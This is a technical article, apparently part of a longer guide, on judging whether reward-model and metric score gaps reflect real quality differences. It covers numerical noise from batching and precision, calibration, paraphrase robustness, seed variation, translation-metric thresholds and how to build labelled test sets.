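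Running the same program again does not reveal this noise, because the same batch shape normally leads to the same order of addition and so to the same score. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) reports that repeated runs of text classifiers under identical settings gave results that matched to the last bit. Scoring a pair three times and getting the same digits shows that the calculation is repeatable, but the scores could still be off by several steps.

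Each layer of the network passes its rounding errors to the next. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares a 22-layer language model run in bf16 and fp16 to find where the two versions choose different tokens. The gap between the two leading candidates for the next token predicted where this happened, but the size of the accumulated error did not. The median gap was about 5.9 in matched cases where the outputs agreed, and about 0.00001 where they diverged. In the same way, ordinary numerical noise reverses a reward model's ranking when the score gap is already small.

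Padding can cause much larger errors. To process responses of different lengths together, software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones and marks them to be ignored. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 small text classifiers and found that changing the amount of padding altered about 10% of the predicted labels, more than changing any other setting they tried. All of these changes were in classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model. Filler on the left pushed the real tokens into higher-numbered positions, so the network received a different input. No labels changed with two newer pretrained models, which represent position differently.

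A fault of this kind can change even a large gap. Rounding changed labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied, while the padding fault also changed confident predictions. Errors in the chat template, the markers that indicate where the prompt ends and the response begins, can also change large gaps. Skywork warns in its model card that one way of applying the template duplicates the marker at the start of the text, and that the default version of one software component may make the 27B model significantly worse.

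### The RewardBench reproducibility case

Rounding and outright faults can appear together. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* begins with a user who tested one reward model on the same preference pairs with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3, and got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%.

The RewardBench developers then ran five copies of a single input through a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older type of network. The scores should have been identical, but they were −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. The calculation used fp16, whose values in this range are at most 0.002 apart, so the scores were spread over nearly 400 steps, far more than ordinary rounding would produce. The developers traced the problem to a widely used software library, which mishandled batches for DeBERTa without any warning or error message. A reward model of another type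 gave all five copies the same score, −1.1133.

They also found that, for one model, the software had cut off the ends of long inputs and left out the marker the program uses to locate the score, and that the user's original test had used the wrong chat template. Correcting the template raised the average score of the preferred responses from 2.68 to 3.61, while changing the batch size had moved it by only about 0.01.

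With the user's template, accuracy on 985 prompts was 43.1% at a batch size of 1 and 47.7% at 5. After the developers turned off truncation of long inputs and moved the padding to the left, it stayed between 46.5% and 47.9% across five batch sizes. A stronger reward model's accuracy still varied a little, from 76.4% at a batch size of 1 to 77.6% at 20, a net difference of 11 pairs. Its average score gap only changed from 2.64 to 2.63, so the average alone would not have shown that any rankings had changed.

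Interconnects concluded that an error of 1% to 3% was unavoidable in most results of this kind. That conclusion is now out of date. According to *CoRun* (2026), software from Thinking Machines and two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, can now use "batch-invariant" routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. Kasa and colleagues found that such routines made results identical to the last bit across batch sizes, but took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long on large batches. The routines do not fix errors caused by a wrong template or a missing marker.

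Users still run into such faults. ArmoRM labelled most of Skywork's training pairs. On its discussion page, the user karthikramen reported in *batched predictions with padding through the model don't seem to work correctly* that responses scored differently in a padded batch than alone. The user first suspected the padding and eventually blamed a compressed, 8-bit version of the model. In *Reward model returns 0 scores for all cases*, another user, iseesaw, ran a Skywork model on four GPUs and got a score of 0 for every response. Skywork could not reproduce the fault and recommended newer software. A spot check on two or three pairs would catch the zeros, but it might miss the difference between batched and individual scores if it scored each response separately.

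### How large the noise is

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured ordinary rounding noise in a way that applies well to reward models. At 32,640 positions in a text, they recorded the gap between a small language model's scores for its top two next-token candidates. They then repeated the calculation in a batch of 32 and recorded how much each gap changed.

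| Format | Smallest change | 99.9% of changes no larger than | Reversed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |
| fp16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| fp32 | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 |

The smallest nonzero changes in the gaps match one step, the spacing between adjacent representable numbers near 12 in each format. In bf16 and fp16, about half of the gaps did not change, and 99.9% changed by no more than six steps. If a reward model behaves similarly, a bf16 gap of 0.0625 between scores near 12 is only one step and can't be distinguished from rounding error. A gap of 22.875 is about 60 times as large as six bf16 steps (0.375), so rounding is very unlikely to explain it.

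Reward models may differ from this one small language model, but other measurements support the same conclusion. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, studied activation probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal state, for example to detect misuse. The simplest probe calculates a weighted sum of that state, as the last layer of a reward model does. Changing the batch size disturbed the internal state about eight times as much in bf16 as in fp16, as expected from fp16's three extra fraction bits (2^3 = 8). Yet changing the batch size or number format reversed only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts, and in fp32, changing the batch size reversed none of 201,960 classifications.

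Numerical error can be much larger in rare cases than in typical ones. When Kasa and colleagues changed the batch size in 226,104 fp32 comparisons, no label changed and every probability moved by less than 0.00001. In bf16, one prediction moved by 56.7 percentage points. An average noise level taken from another model therefore can't replace rescoring the pair in question.

A translation metric's results can depend heavily on the numerical format. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran COMET in several formats and measured its accuracy, meaning how often it ranked pairs of translation systems as human judges had. For English to German, fp32 and fp16 gave the same average score to three figures, 0.822, and the same accuracy, 0.885. An 8-bit version raised the average score to 0.852, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the translations, but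 cut the accuracy to 0.385, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

That 8-bit version is an example of quantisation, which stores a network's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, in very few bits to save memory and time. Quantisation changes the network itself, so it makes sense to treat a quantised reward model as a different scorer that needs its own tests. Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether the two versions agree. When Shewale and colleagues quantised a Skywork model with 1 billion parameters to 4 bits, its accuracy on 2,985 preference pairs fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%, but its ranking changed on 119 pairs, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

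4-bit quantisation changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of rankings across eight reward models and four quantisation methods. Shewale and colleagues estimate the chance of a reversal from σ, the standard deviation of the change that quantisation makes to the score gap. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, a gap equal to σ has a 16% chance of reversing, and a gap of 2σ has a 2% chance. This formula overestimated the total number of reversals in all 30 combinations they tested, but it correctly predicted that reversals would be concentrated among small gaps. In every combination, at least 89% of the reversals had an original gap below 2σ. For the Skywork models, σ ranged from about 1 point to more than 2, far above the rounding noise in the table, so a half-point gap in bf16 may reverse in a 4-bit version of the same model.

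### A rescoring procedure

A tester can measure the noise on a particular pair in a few minutes:

1. Fix the template and print the exact tokens that reach the network. Check that the start marker appears once, that the response is complete, and that the end marker is present. If the model card lists example scores, reproduce them.
2. Score each response alone, twice. The scores should match exactly. If they don't, look for a random element, such as a training feature that someone has left switched on.
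3. Score the pair again in batches of several sizes, such as 2, 8 and 32. Include some batches with much longer responses, to force padding, and try both bf16 and fp16.
4. Each time, write down the score gap as well as the two scores.
5. Repeat the calculation in fp32, with the weights and all the intermediate steps in that format, and use the fp32 gap as the reference.
6. Find the largest difference between any of the other gaps and the reference. Call the pair a tie if its gap is no larger than that.

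The gap matters more than the scores because errors in the two scores may cancel or add up. If both scores rise by 0.25, the gap stays the same, but if one rises by 0.25 and the other falls by 0.25, the gap changes by 0.5.

Suppose that the answers with scores of 12.3125 and 12.25 produce these results (the numbers are invented):

| Setting | Score gap |
|---|---|
| bf16, each response alone | 0.0625 |
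| bf16, batch of 8 | −0.0625 |
| bf16, batch of 32 with long responses | 0.1250 |
| fp16, each response alone | 0.0234 |
| fp32, each response alone | 0.0187 |
| fp32, batch of 32 | 0.0187 |

The largest departure from the fp32 gap is 0.106, which exceeds the original gap of 0.0625, so the original gap counts as a tie. In fp32 the first answer does score slightly higher, but by the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.0187 gives only a 50.5% probability that it is preferred. If the tester plans to use the reward model in bf16, the tie is the more relevant result, because the choice between these answers would depend on which batch they were in.

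Testing at one length and one batch size can miss the noise completely. With texts of 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no change in any gap at batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. With 384 tokens, more than half of the gaps changed at batch sizes of 8 and 16, but none changed at 32. In another test, batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, presumably because the GPU added the numbers in the same order for all three. Results at different batch sizes are therefore not independent measurements. Dividing their spread by the square root of their number, as for a standard error, underestimates the noise, so the largest change is a safer guide.

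With only a handful of settings, a tester may want to double that largest change before using it as a threshold. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty double theirs, arguing that one score may fall while the other rises. That argument applies to noise measured on single scores, but they measured it on the gap, which already reflects both movements. Their doubling is therefore extra caution, which is reasonable after six trials.

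Running a model in fp32 takes roughly twice the memory and computing time of a 16-bit format. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weights take up about 32 gigabytes instead of 16. It's also worth confirming which format the program used, because Zouhar and colleagues found that loading COMET's weights directly in fp16 still produced an fp32 calculation.

For a test set of thousands of pairs, the tester can measure the noise on a few hundred, then use fp32 to rescore only the pairs with small gaps. Kasa and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on their classifiers. They recalculated the 22% of predictions with the narrowest margins and caught all 44 label changes in examples they had not used to choose the cut-off. Pairs that remain tied should stay in the results as ties, because dropping them would remove cases where the scorer failed to find a difference.

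### Language models used as judges

A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict is more sensitive to numerical noise, because one changed word can change the text that follows. In Khatri's experiments, changing the batch size in bf16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs. By the twentieth token, the texts had diverged for 25% of inputs. Where they had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with about 0.1% where they had not. In fp32, the generated tokens stayed the same.

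Numerical error can still change a model's output when the temperature is set to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Yuan and colleagues ran language models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations in bf16, and zero in fp32. Those models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but a judge that reasons at length generates text in the same way.

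Yuan and colleagues recommend fp32 for a single run at zero temperature. Otherwise, they advise sampling several times at a higher temperature, which makes token choice partly random, and reporting the average with error bars. For a judge, that means sampling verdicts on the same pair repeatedly and recording how often each answer wins. If the judge were equally likely to pick either answer, ten samples would split 9 to 1 or more unevenly only about 2% of the time, so such a split is good evidence of a consistent preference. A 6 to 4 split is not good evidence, because its standard error is about 15 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 would take about 100 samples.

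If the judge answers with a single letter, a tester can use a method that needs less computation. Shewale and colleagues measured the score gap as the difference between the scores a judge assigned to the tokens "A" and "B" just before its verdict, averaged over both orders of the two answers. A tester can apply the same rescoring procedure to this gap as to a reward model's.

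## Judging whether a real score gap means better quality

A score gap can be far larger than numerical error even when the worse text has the higher score. In *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*, a post on the forum for DeepLearning.AI's online courses, the user Sabaina_Haroon reported an example involving a hate-speech classifier that a course exercise used as a reward model. The classifier outputs separate scores for "not hate" and "hate", and the exercise uses the "not hate" score as the reward. "I hate you" received a reward of 4.708, higher than the 4.620 for "I do not hate you".

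Rounding can't explain the gap of 0.088, which is more than 180,000 fp32 steps wide. But the difference in probability is tiny, because the classifier gave both sentences a more than 99.98% chance of not being hate speech. Even "I hate you and want to kill you Roberta" got 99.97%, with a score of 4.306. Someone on the forum suggested that the model was too small to be accurate. Or the classifier may have been working as intended. Hate speech usually means abuse aimed at a group, such as the followers of a religion, so a classifier trained to find it may have learned to ignore personal hostility. In that case, the gap is unrelated to how hostile the sentences are.

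To interpret a score gap, a tester needs to know how large the reward model's gaps usually are when one answer is better and when neither is. At least five checks can help, and a gap may pass some and fail others.

### How often people agree with a gap of that size

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives match how often people prefer each response. Among pairs with a predicted probability of 80%, for example, people should prefer the higher-scoring response 80% of the time.

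To check this, the tester groups held-back pairs with similar gaps, then compares the average prediction in each group with the share of pairs in which people agreed. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

| Score gap | Pairs | Average prediction | People agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 400 | 62% | 56% |
| 1 to 3 | 400 | 87% | 70% |
| Above 3 | 200 | 98% | 84% |

The expected calibration error is the average difference between the last two columns, weighted by the number of pairs. Here it is 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 17 + 0.2 × 14 = 12 percentage points. People agree more often when the gap is larger, but less often than the formula predicts.

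This calculation is easy to get wrong because preference datasets usually list the better response first. If a program predicts whether the first response will win, the correct answer is always yes, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears to have a large error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids the problem by including every pair in both orders. Predicting whether the higher-scoring response will win, as in the table, also works.

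The invented error of 12 points is realistic. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports that a reward model had an error of 14.5 points and an accuracy of 72.3% on data similar to its training data.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, investigated how score gaps become too large. A gap depends on the size of the final layer's weights and on the distance between the network's internal states for the two responses. During training, the overall size of the weights hardly changed, but the distance between the internal states kept growing, much more for some pairs than for others. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how the developers trained the model, so a gap of 5 from one model may be weaker evidence of better quality than a gap of 2 from another.

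Rescaling the gaps can often correct this. In the invented example, halving every gap changes the predictions to about 56%, 72% and 88% and reduces the calibration error to below 2 points. *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model trained on users' conversations with chatbots, similarly fits a curve with two adjustable parameters to half of a benchmark's pairs. The calibration error on the other half is below 3 points.

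Halving the gaps doesn't change which response scores higher, so the invented model still ranks only 67% of pairs correctly. A scorer that predicted 50% for every pair would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't identify the better response. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models' calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy on a benchmark, which is a good reason to report both.

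Calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Thies and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of weather. If it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, the forecasts look perfect on average. Similarly, when two scores differ by 1, people might prefer the higher-scored response in 90% of arithmetic pairs but only 56% of poem pairs. The average is 73%, as the formula predicts.

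Reward models behave differently on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) took 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. The relationship varied by prompt, so the same score gap could mean a large difference in rank on one prompt and a small difference on another. A calibration check is therefore most useful when its pairs resemble the pair being judged.

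### How far apart equally good answers score

Another approach is to look at the score gaps between equally good answers. Malik and colleagues included 102 prompts for this purpose in RewardBench 2, in a subset called Ties. One of them is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

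The Ties score combines two tests. One checks whether all the right answers score higher than all the wrong ones. The other checks whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers. Two invented scorers show the difference:

| Answer | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Green | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Blue | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Violet | 4.9 | 4.0 |
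| Pink (wrong) | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Both scorers put every right answer above every wrong one. Scorer A's right answers range from 4.9 to 6.1, a spread of 1.2, and the lowest of them is 1.7 above the best wrong answer. Scorer A passes because this margin is larger than the spread. Scorer B fails because its spread is 4.0 and its margin is only 1.0. It puts a gap of 1.8 between red and green, which are equally good, but a gap of only 1.0 between violet, which is right, and pink, which is wrong. A language model trained on scorer B's scores would be rewarded more for switching from violet to red than for switching from pink to violet.

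High accuracy elsewhere doesn't guarantee a good result on Ties. Malik and colleagues report that the model with the best overall average (84.1), an 8B Skywork model from the V2 series, scored 81.2 on Ties. Two models from ContextualAI had lower averages but scored above 90 on Ties.

A tester can apply the same idea to any prompt by writing several equally good answers, scoring them, and checking whether the gap in question is larger than their spread. The distance between the highest and lowest score tends to grow as more answers are added, a problem the standard deviation doesn't have. If the scores follow a bell curve, that distance averages 1.1 standard deviations for two answers, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten.

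Equally good answers are harder to find when the answers are long. "Red" and "green" are equally correct when a prompt asks for any color, but readers rarely all agree that two letters of complaint are equally good. If some of the supposedly equal answers are better than others, the spread of their scores includes real differences in quality, and a yardstick based on that spread is too strict.

### Rewording the answers

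Rewording avoids much of this difficulty, since a careful paraphrase should leave an answer about as good as it was. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs from the original RewardBench in 28 ways and measured how often reward models still ranked them correctly. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitated everyday variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and a third group targeted code, mathematics or safety.

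They mainly compared rankings rather than scores. Putting quotation marks around an answer arguably makes its style worse, so a slightly lower score might be fair. But if both answers get quotation marks, their ranking shouldn't change.

The tests included the two Skywork models from the apples example. The starting accuracies differ from row to row because each change applied only to some of the pairs:

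| Change | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% |

A reward model may also score well because it favours a particular answer format. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every right answer appears in a box and every wrong answer follows the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, both models lost at least 19 points, which suggests that format partly explained their original scores. The apples pair avoids this problem because its two answers have the same layout.

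The drop in the last row is large but less informative about quality. The test added the comment "bad" after each line of the correct code and "good" after each line of the incorrect code, and a human reader might also question code whose comments call it bad.

Paraphrasing is the most relevant change for ordinary use. The Skywork models lost 15 and 16 points under it, and five other scorers lost between 8 and 14. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. Some paraphrases may have removed whatever made the better answer better, in which case the scorer was right to change its ranking. Even so, wording probably explains a good part of a loss as large as 16 points.

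Training can reduce this sensitivity. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On the harder chat pairs, the average drop in accuracy across all the changes shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

To check a single gap, a tester can write four rewordings of each answer. With the originals, that makes five versions of each and 25 gaps. If the same answer wins in nearly all of them, the gap doesn't depend much on wording. The 25 gaps aren't independent, since each version appears in five of them, so 25 wins are weaker evidence than wins on 25 separate pairs would be. This check would suit the hate-speech classifier well, because it takes only a minute to score "I hate you!" and "I don't hate you" and see whether such small changes move the scores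 by more than 0.088.

### Training the scorer again

The final layer's starting weights and the order of the training pairs are random. If a developer retrains the same reward model with a different random seed, its scores will differ slightly, and a particular gap may not reappear.

*Helping or Herding?* tests this with five copies of a language model, each pretrained from scratch with a different seed and then used to train five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest model size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

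This disagreement is less alarming than it sounds, because two random choices from 16 would differ 94% of the time, and the best few responses may have been almost equally good. But it does mean that one reward model can't be substituted for another with the same accuracy when judging a particular pair.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much the gaps themselves vary. They trained ten reward models on the same data and applied them to pairs from RewardBench, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. They report variances, whose square roots give these typical standard deviations across the ten models:

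| Type of pair | Score of the better response | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Harder chat | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Safety | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The scores vary across models by about 2 points for every type of pair, but much of that variation cancels when one score in a pair is subtracted from the other, as expected if each model has its own arbitrary zero. The remaining variation depends heavily on the task. For these models, a gap of 1 is about ten standard deviations on a typical reasoning pair but less than one on a typical chat pair.

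These figures probably understate how much fully separate reward models would disagree. Banerjee and colleagues call their ten models independently trained, but according to an appendix, the models are ten final layers trained on top of one shared, frozen network. *Helping or Herding?* reports that reward models from the same pretraining run agree with each other more than models from different runs do.

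How reliable a gap looks also depends on whether one measures the variation in scores or in gaps. *RewardUQ* gives each score an interval, the average across several copies of the reward model plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation. It counts a ranking as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap. For the reasoning pairs above, intervals of plus or minus one standard deviation would overlap for any gap below about 4, even though the typical gap varies by only about 0.1 across the ten models. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem with a training penalty that keeps the copies' scores near a common zero. For a single pair, it is simpler to calculate the gap in each copy and take the standard deviation of those gaps.

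Most people who download a reward model get one copy and can't afford to train more. They can run other reward models on the same pair, but the models' scales differ, so only the direction of the gaps is comparable. Agreement between models doesn't prove quality, because copies trained on the same data can learn the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* shows a long reply that got a high score from every copy in the group even though it failed to answer the user's question.

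### What score difference people notice

Translation researchers have worked on this problem for longer. For years they relied on BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, and they knew from experience roughly how many points mattered. That experience didn't apply to learned metrics such as COMET, which came later and use different scales.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, set out to replace it with measurements. They used Microsoft's private collection of human ratings, which covers 6,530 pairs of translation systems and 94 languages. For each pair, they calculated the difference between the two systems' average metric scores. Then, for each size of difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how often the metric and the human raters favoured the same system. A smooth curve fitted to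 those results gives the difference needed for each level of agreement:

| Metric | 70% agreement | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| COMET (2022) | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

So a 1-point improvement is strong evidence of better quality on the 2022 COMET scale but weak evidence on the BLEU scale. Unlike a Bradley-Terry calibration check, this method doesn't need the metric to predict a probability, so it works for any scorer. It also allows for a metric that never becomes fully reliable, because the data determine the height at which the curve levels off. The curve is less trustworthy for score gaps near zero, where it gives slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing.

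Kocmi and colleagues warn against treating the thresholds as universal. When they tested the thresholds on 1,414 system pairs from a public translation competition, COMET agreed with people more often than the table predicts, while an older version that works without reference translations agreed less often. A 2-point gain in BLEU matched human judgement about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the two systems.

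The thresholds also apply to averages over whole test sets, in which errors on individual sentences largely cancel out. So a difference of 0.56 on the COMET scale between two translations of one sentence doesn't mean that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 80% of the time.

Later work applies the same idea to individual comparisons. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does this for language models used as judges. It averages a judge's score gap over both orders of the two answers, sorts the comparisons into ten equal groups by predicted confidence, and measures how often people agree with the judge in each group. It treats an average error above 7 points as a breakdown in calibration. For reward models, *WildReward* plots accuracy and the share of pairs that remain against the smallest score gap a user will accept. The user can then choose a threshold and send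 the pairs below it to a person or a stronger model.

### Gaps between prompts and groups

All five yardsticks are for comparing two answers to the same prompt. Score gaps between answers to different prompts are harder to interpret, partly because preference training leaves the zero point arbitrary for each prompt. COMET's scores don't have this arbitrary zero, but they can still differ greatly between groups of equally good translations.

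Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, studied English texts translated into five Indian languages, with 1,400 translations in each. In one example, human annotators gave full marks to both the Malayalam and the Hindi translations of a sentence about hydrogen ions, but COMET scored the Malayalam one 95.6 and the Hindi one 33.0.

Salvin and Hingmire tested how much the writing system affects scores by converting the translations into Latin letters and scoring them again, leaving the words and human ratings unchanged. The score for one perfect Malayalam translation fell from 94.4 to 56.2. Average scores fell by 15 points for Gujarati and 3 for Hindi, but rose by 1 for Marathi. The likely cause is COMET's tokeniser, which splits text into pieces before the network processes it. Its vocabulary contains few whole words in Indian languages, so it breaks them into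 short fragments that carry little information.

Whether a language used the Devanagari script (as Hindi and Marathi do) accounted for 22.9% of the variation in COMET scores before the conversion and 1.5% afterwards. The 22.9% may overstate the effect of the script, since the languages differ in other ways and some of the translations may have been better. But the distortion still seems large, because average scores for Gujarati and Hindi were 13.95 points apart in their own scripts and 2.29 apart in Latin letters. Someone who applied the threshold of 0.56 to the original difference would have been very confident that the Gujarati translations were better.

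Converting all the text into Latin letters doesn't solve the problem, because it reduced COMET's agreement with the annotators in all five languages. Salvin and Hingmire instead adjust the scores so that each language has the same distribution. The median Hindi translation, for example, gets the same score as the median Gujarati one. This adjustment preserves the order within each language and raised the correlation with human ratings across all the languages from 0.300 to 0.399.

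If one language's translations really are worse on average, the adjustment hides that by giving every language the same score distribution, much as removing each prompt's own level discarded information in the *Poolwise* experiments. The most direct remedy is to have people rate a sample from every group. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses human grades this way to check a method for making scores comparable between search queries. The method estimates the probability that a person will rate a document as useful or better, and across 7,080 human grades its predictions were off by an average of 5.4 percentage points.

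### One gap against five yardsticks

Suppose that a reward model gives two explanations of why the sky is blue scores of 3.1 and 1.9. Rescoring changes the gap of 1.2 by no more than 0.1, so it is not a numerical error. The tester then applies all five yardsticks (the results are invented):

| Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The formula predicts 77% agreement, but people agree with gaps of this size 66% of the time |
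| Equally good answers | Five explanations that readers rated as equal have scores from 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Rewording | The higher-scoring explanation wins 21 of 25 comparisons |
| Retrained copies | Five copies give gaps from 0.2 to 1.6, all in the same direction |
| Human-linked threshold | People reach 75% agreement only when the gap is at least 2.0 |

The retrained copies suggest that the gap isn't an accident of one training run, and the rewordings suggest that it doesn't depend entirely on phrasing. But equally good explanations can score 1.3 points apart, slightly more than the gap in question, and people agree with the model's ranking only about two times in three when the gap is this size. The higher-scoring explanation is probably better, with a probability nearer 66% than 77%. That is good enough for choosing which of two drafts to show a user when little depends on the choice, but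 not for claiming that the reward model has identified the better explanation.

For a single pair, it would be quicker to ask a few people which explanation they prefer. The yardsticks are worth the effort when someone plans to rely on thousands of score gaps that nobody will check. Most of the work can be reused, since the same labelled pairs and retrained copies work for every similar prompt. The equally good answers and the rewordings have to be written again for each new pair.

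## Building a test that the scorer could fail

Measuring how often a scorer is right requires labelled pairs, as do most ways of judging the size of a single score gap. The method of collecting those pairs determines what the result means. A useful test has to include some pairs that a poor scorer would probably get wrong.

Suppose a company runs an online mathematics tutor and wants a reward model to choose between drafts of each reply. The apples pair is encouraging, but pupils ask about much else. The company can build a proper test in eight steps:

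1. Name the target population, for example "questions that pupils sent us last term, with replies from our current language model".
2. Draw prompts at random from that population.
3. Generate the responses with the models whose output the scorer will have to judge.
4. Label the better response in each pair. Use checkable answers where they exist, and otherwise ask people who can't see the scores.
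5. Have several people label the same pairs independently, and measure how often they agree.
6. Add a separate set of hard pairs, in which a superficial feature favours the worse response.
7. Report the accuracy for each subgroup, such as algebra and geometry, as well as the average.
8. Run simple baselines on the same pairs, such as "the longer response wins".

### Where the prompts and responses come from

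The accuracy of Nikulkov's Skywork-trained reward model fell sharply on two other datasets. He also trained a model on each of those, and the full results show that even the ranking of the models depends on the population:

| Trained on | Helpful-Harmless pairs | Skywork pairs | UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-Harmless | 72.2% | 74.0% | 71.1% |
| Skywork | 61.9% | 92.6% | 71.7% |
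| UltraFeedback | 58.1% | 82.6% | 81.1% |

The Helpful-Harmless model comes last on the Skywork pairs, 19 points behind the leader, but first on the Helpful-Harmless pairs, by 10 points. Both rankings are correct for their own population, but neither shows which model would suit a mathematics tutor. The Helpful-Harmless model even did slightly better on Skywork's pairs than on its own, which suggests that Skywork's pairs are easier or have cleaner labels, so a score of 92.6% on them is less impressive than it looks.

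The drop can be just as large when scorers must predict what a particular user would prefer, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests. The 8B Llama model from Skywork's V2 series does very well on general benchmarks, but on this test it was right 67% to 72% of the time, depending on the subject. On questions about lifestyle and personal development, the 1B model from the same series beat it by almost 4 points.

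Once the company has defined its population, it should draw the prompts from it at random. People who choose by hand tend to skip questions that are misspelled, rambling or missing a diagram, and a real tutor receives plenty of those. If the company has a good reason to leave some questions out, it can write down the rule for excluding them before drawing the sample and narrow its claim to match.

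The responses matter as much as the prompts. Mistakes planted in a correct solution are easier to spot than natural ones, although planting them removes the need to label the answers afterward. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected some wrong answers that language models had produced naturally and others from models they had told to make subtle errors. Reward models did worse on the natural errors.

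The source of the responses can also bias the result. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, and found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. If a test takes its right answers from a Llama model and its wrong answers from elsewhere, this bias raises a Llama-based reward model's score. Drawing right and wrong answers from the same pool of models prevents this.

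### Labels and the ceiling they set

Mathematics answers can be hard for a program to label, even when the correct result is known, because they come with different units and rounding and a good deal of surrounding prose. Malik and colleagues first used a language model to decide whether each response matched the reference answer, found that it made mistakes, and then checked every mathematics item by hand.

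Other qualities, such as whether an explanation is clear, need human judgement. Labellers shouldn't see the scores or know which model wrote which response, and the two responses should appear in random order. Labellers also need time and tools. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of labelling training pairs for the V2 series, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when labellers saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what each user wanted, and to 74.2 when they followed a full protocol with search engines and other tools. Although that experiment concerned training data, careless labels do similar damage in a test.

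Even careful labellers disagree, and their disagreement limits the accuracy that any scorer can show. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each labeller finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree on 68% of pairs, q is 80%. Now take a scorer whose true accuracy is a, and compare it with one labeller's verdicts. It matches when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

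measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If the labels are right 80% of the time, even a perfect scorer would agree with them only 80% of the time. A scorer that is right 85% of the time would agree with them 71% of the time, and a reader who didn't know how accurate the labels were would think it mediocre. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raises the accuracy of the labels to 90%, and the same scorer would then agree with them 78% of the time.

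These formulas assume that labellers' mistakes are independent of the scorer's. If both overrate long answers, the scorer's measured accuracy can exceed its true accuracy. Where people disagree because their tastes differ, there's no right answer to recover. If 70% of readers prefer one explanation, the best possible prediction of a random reader's choice is right 70% of the time.

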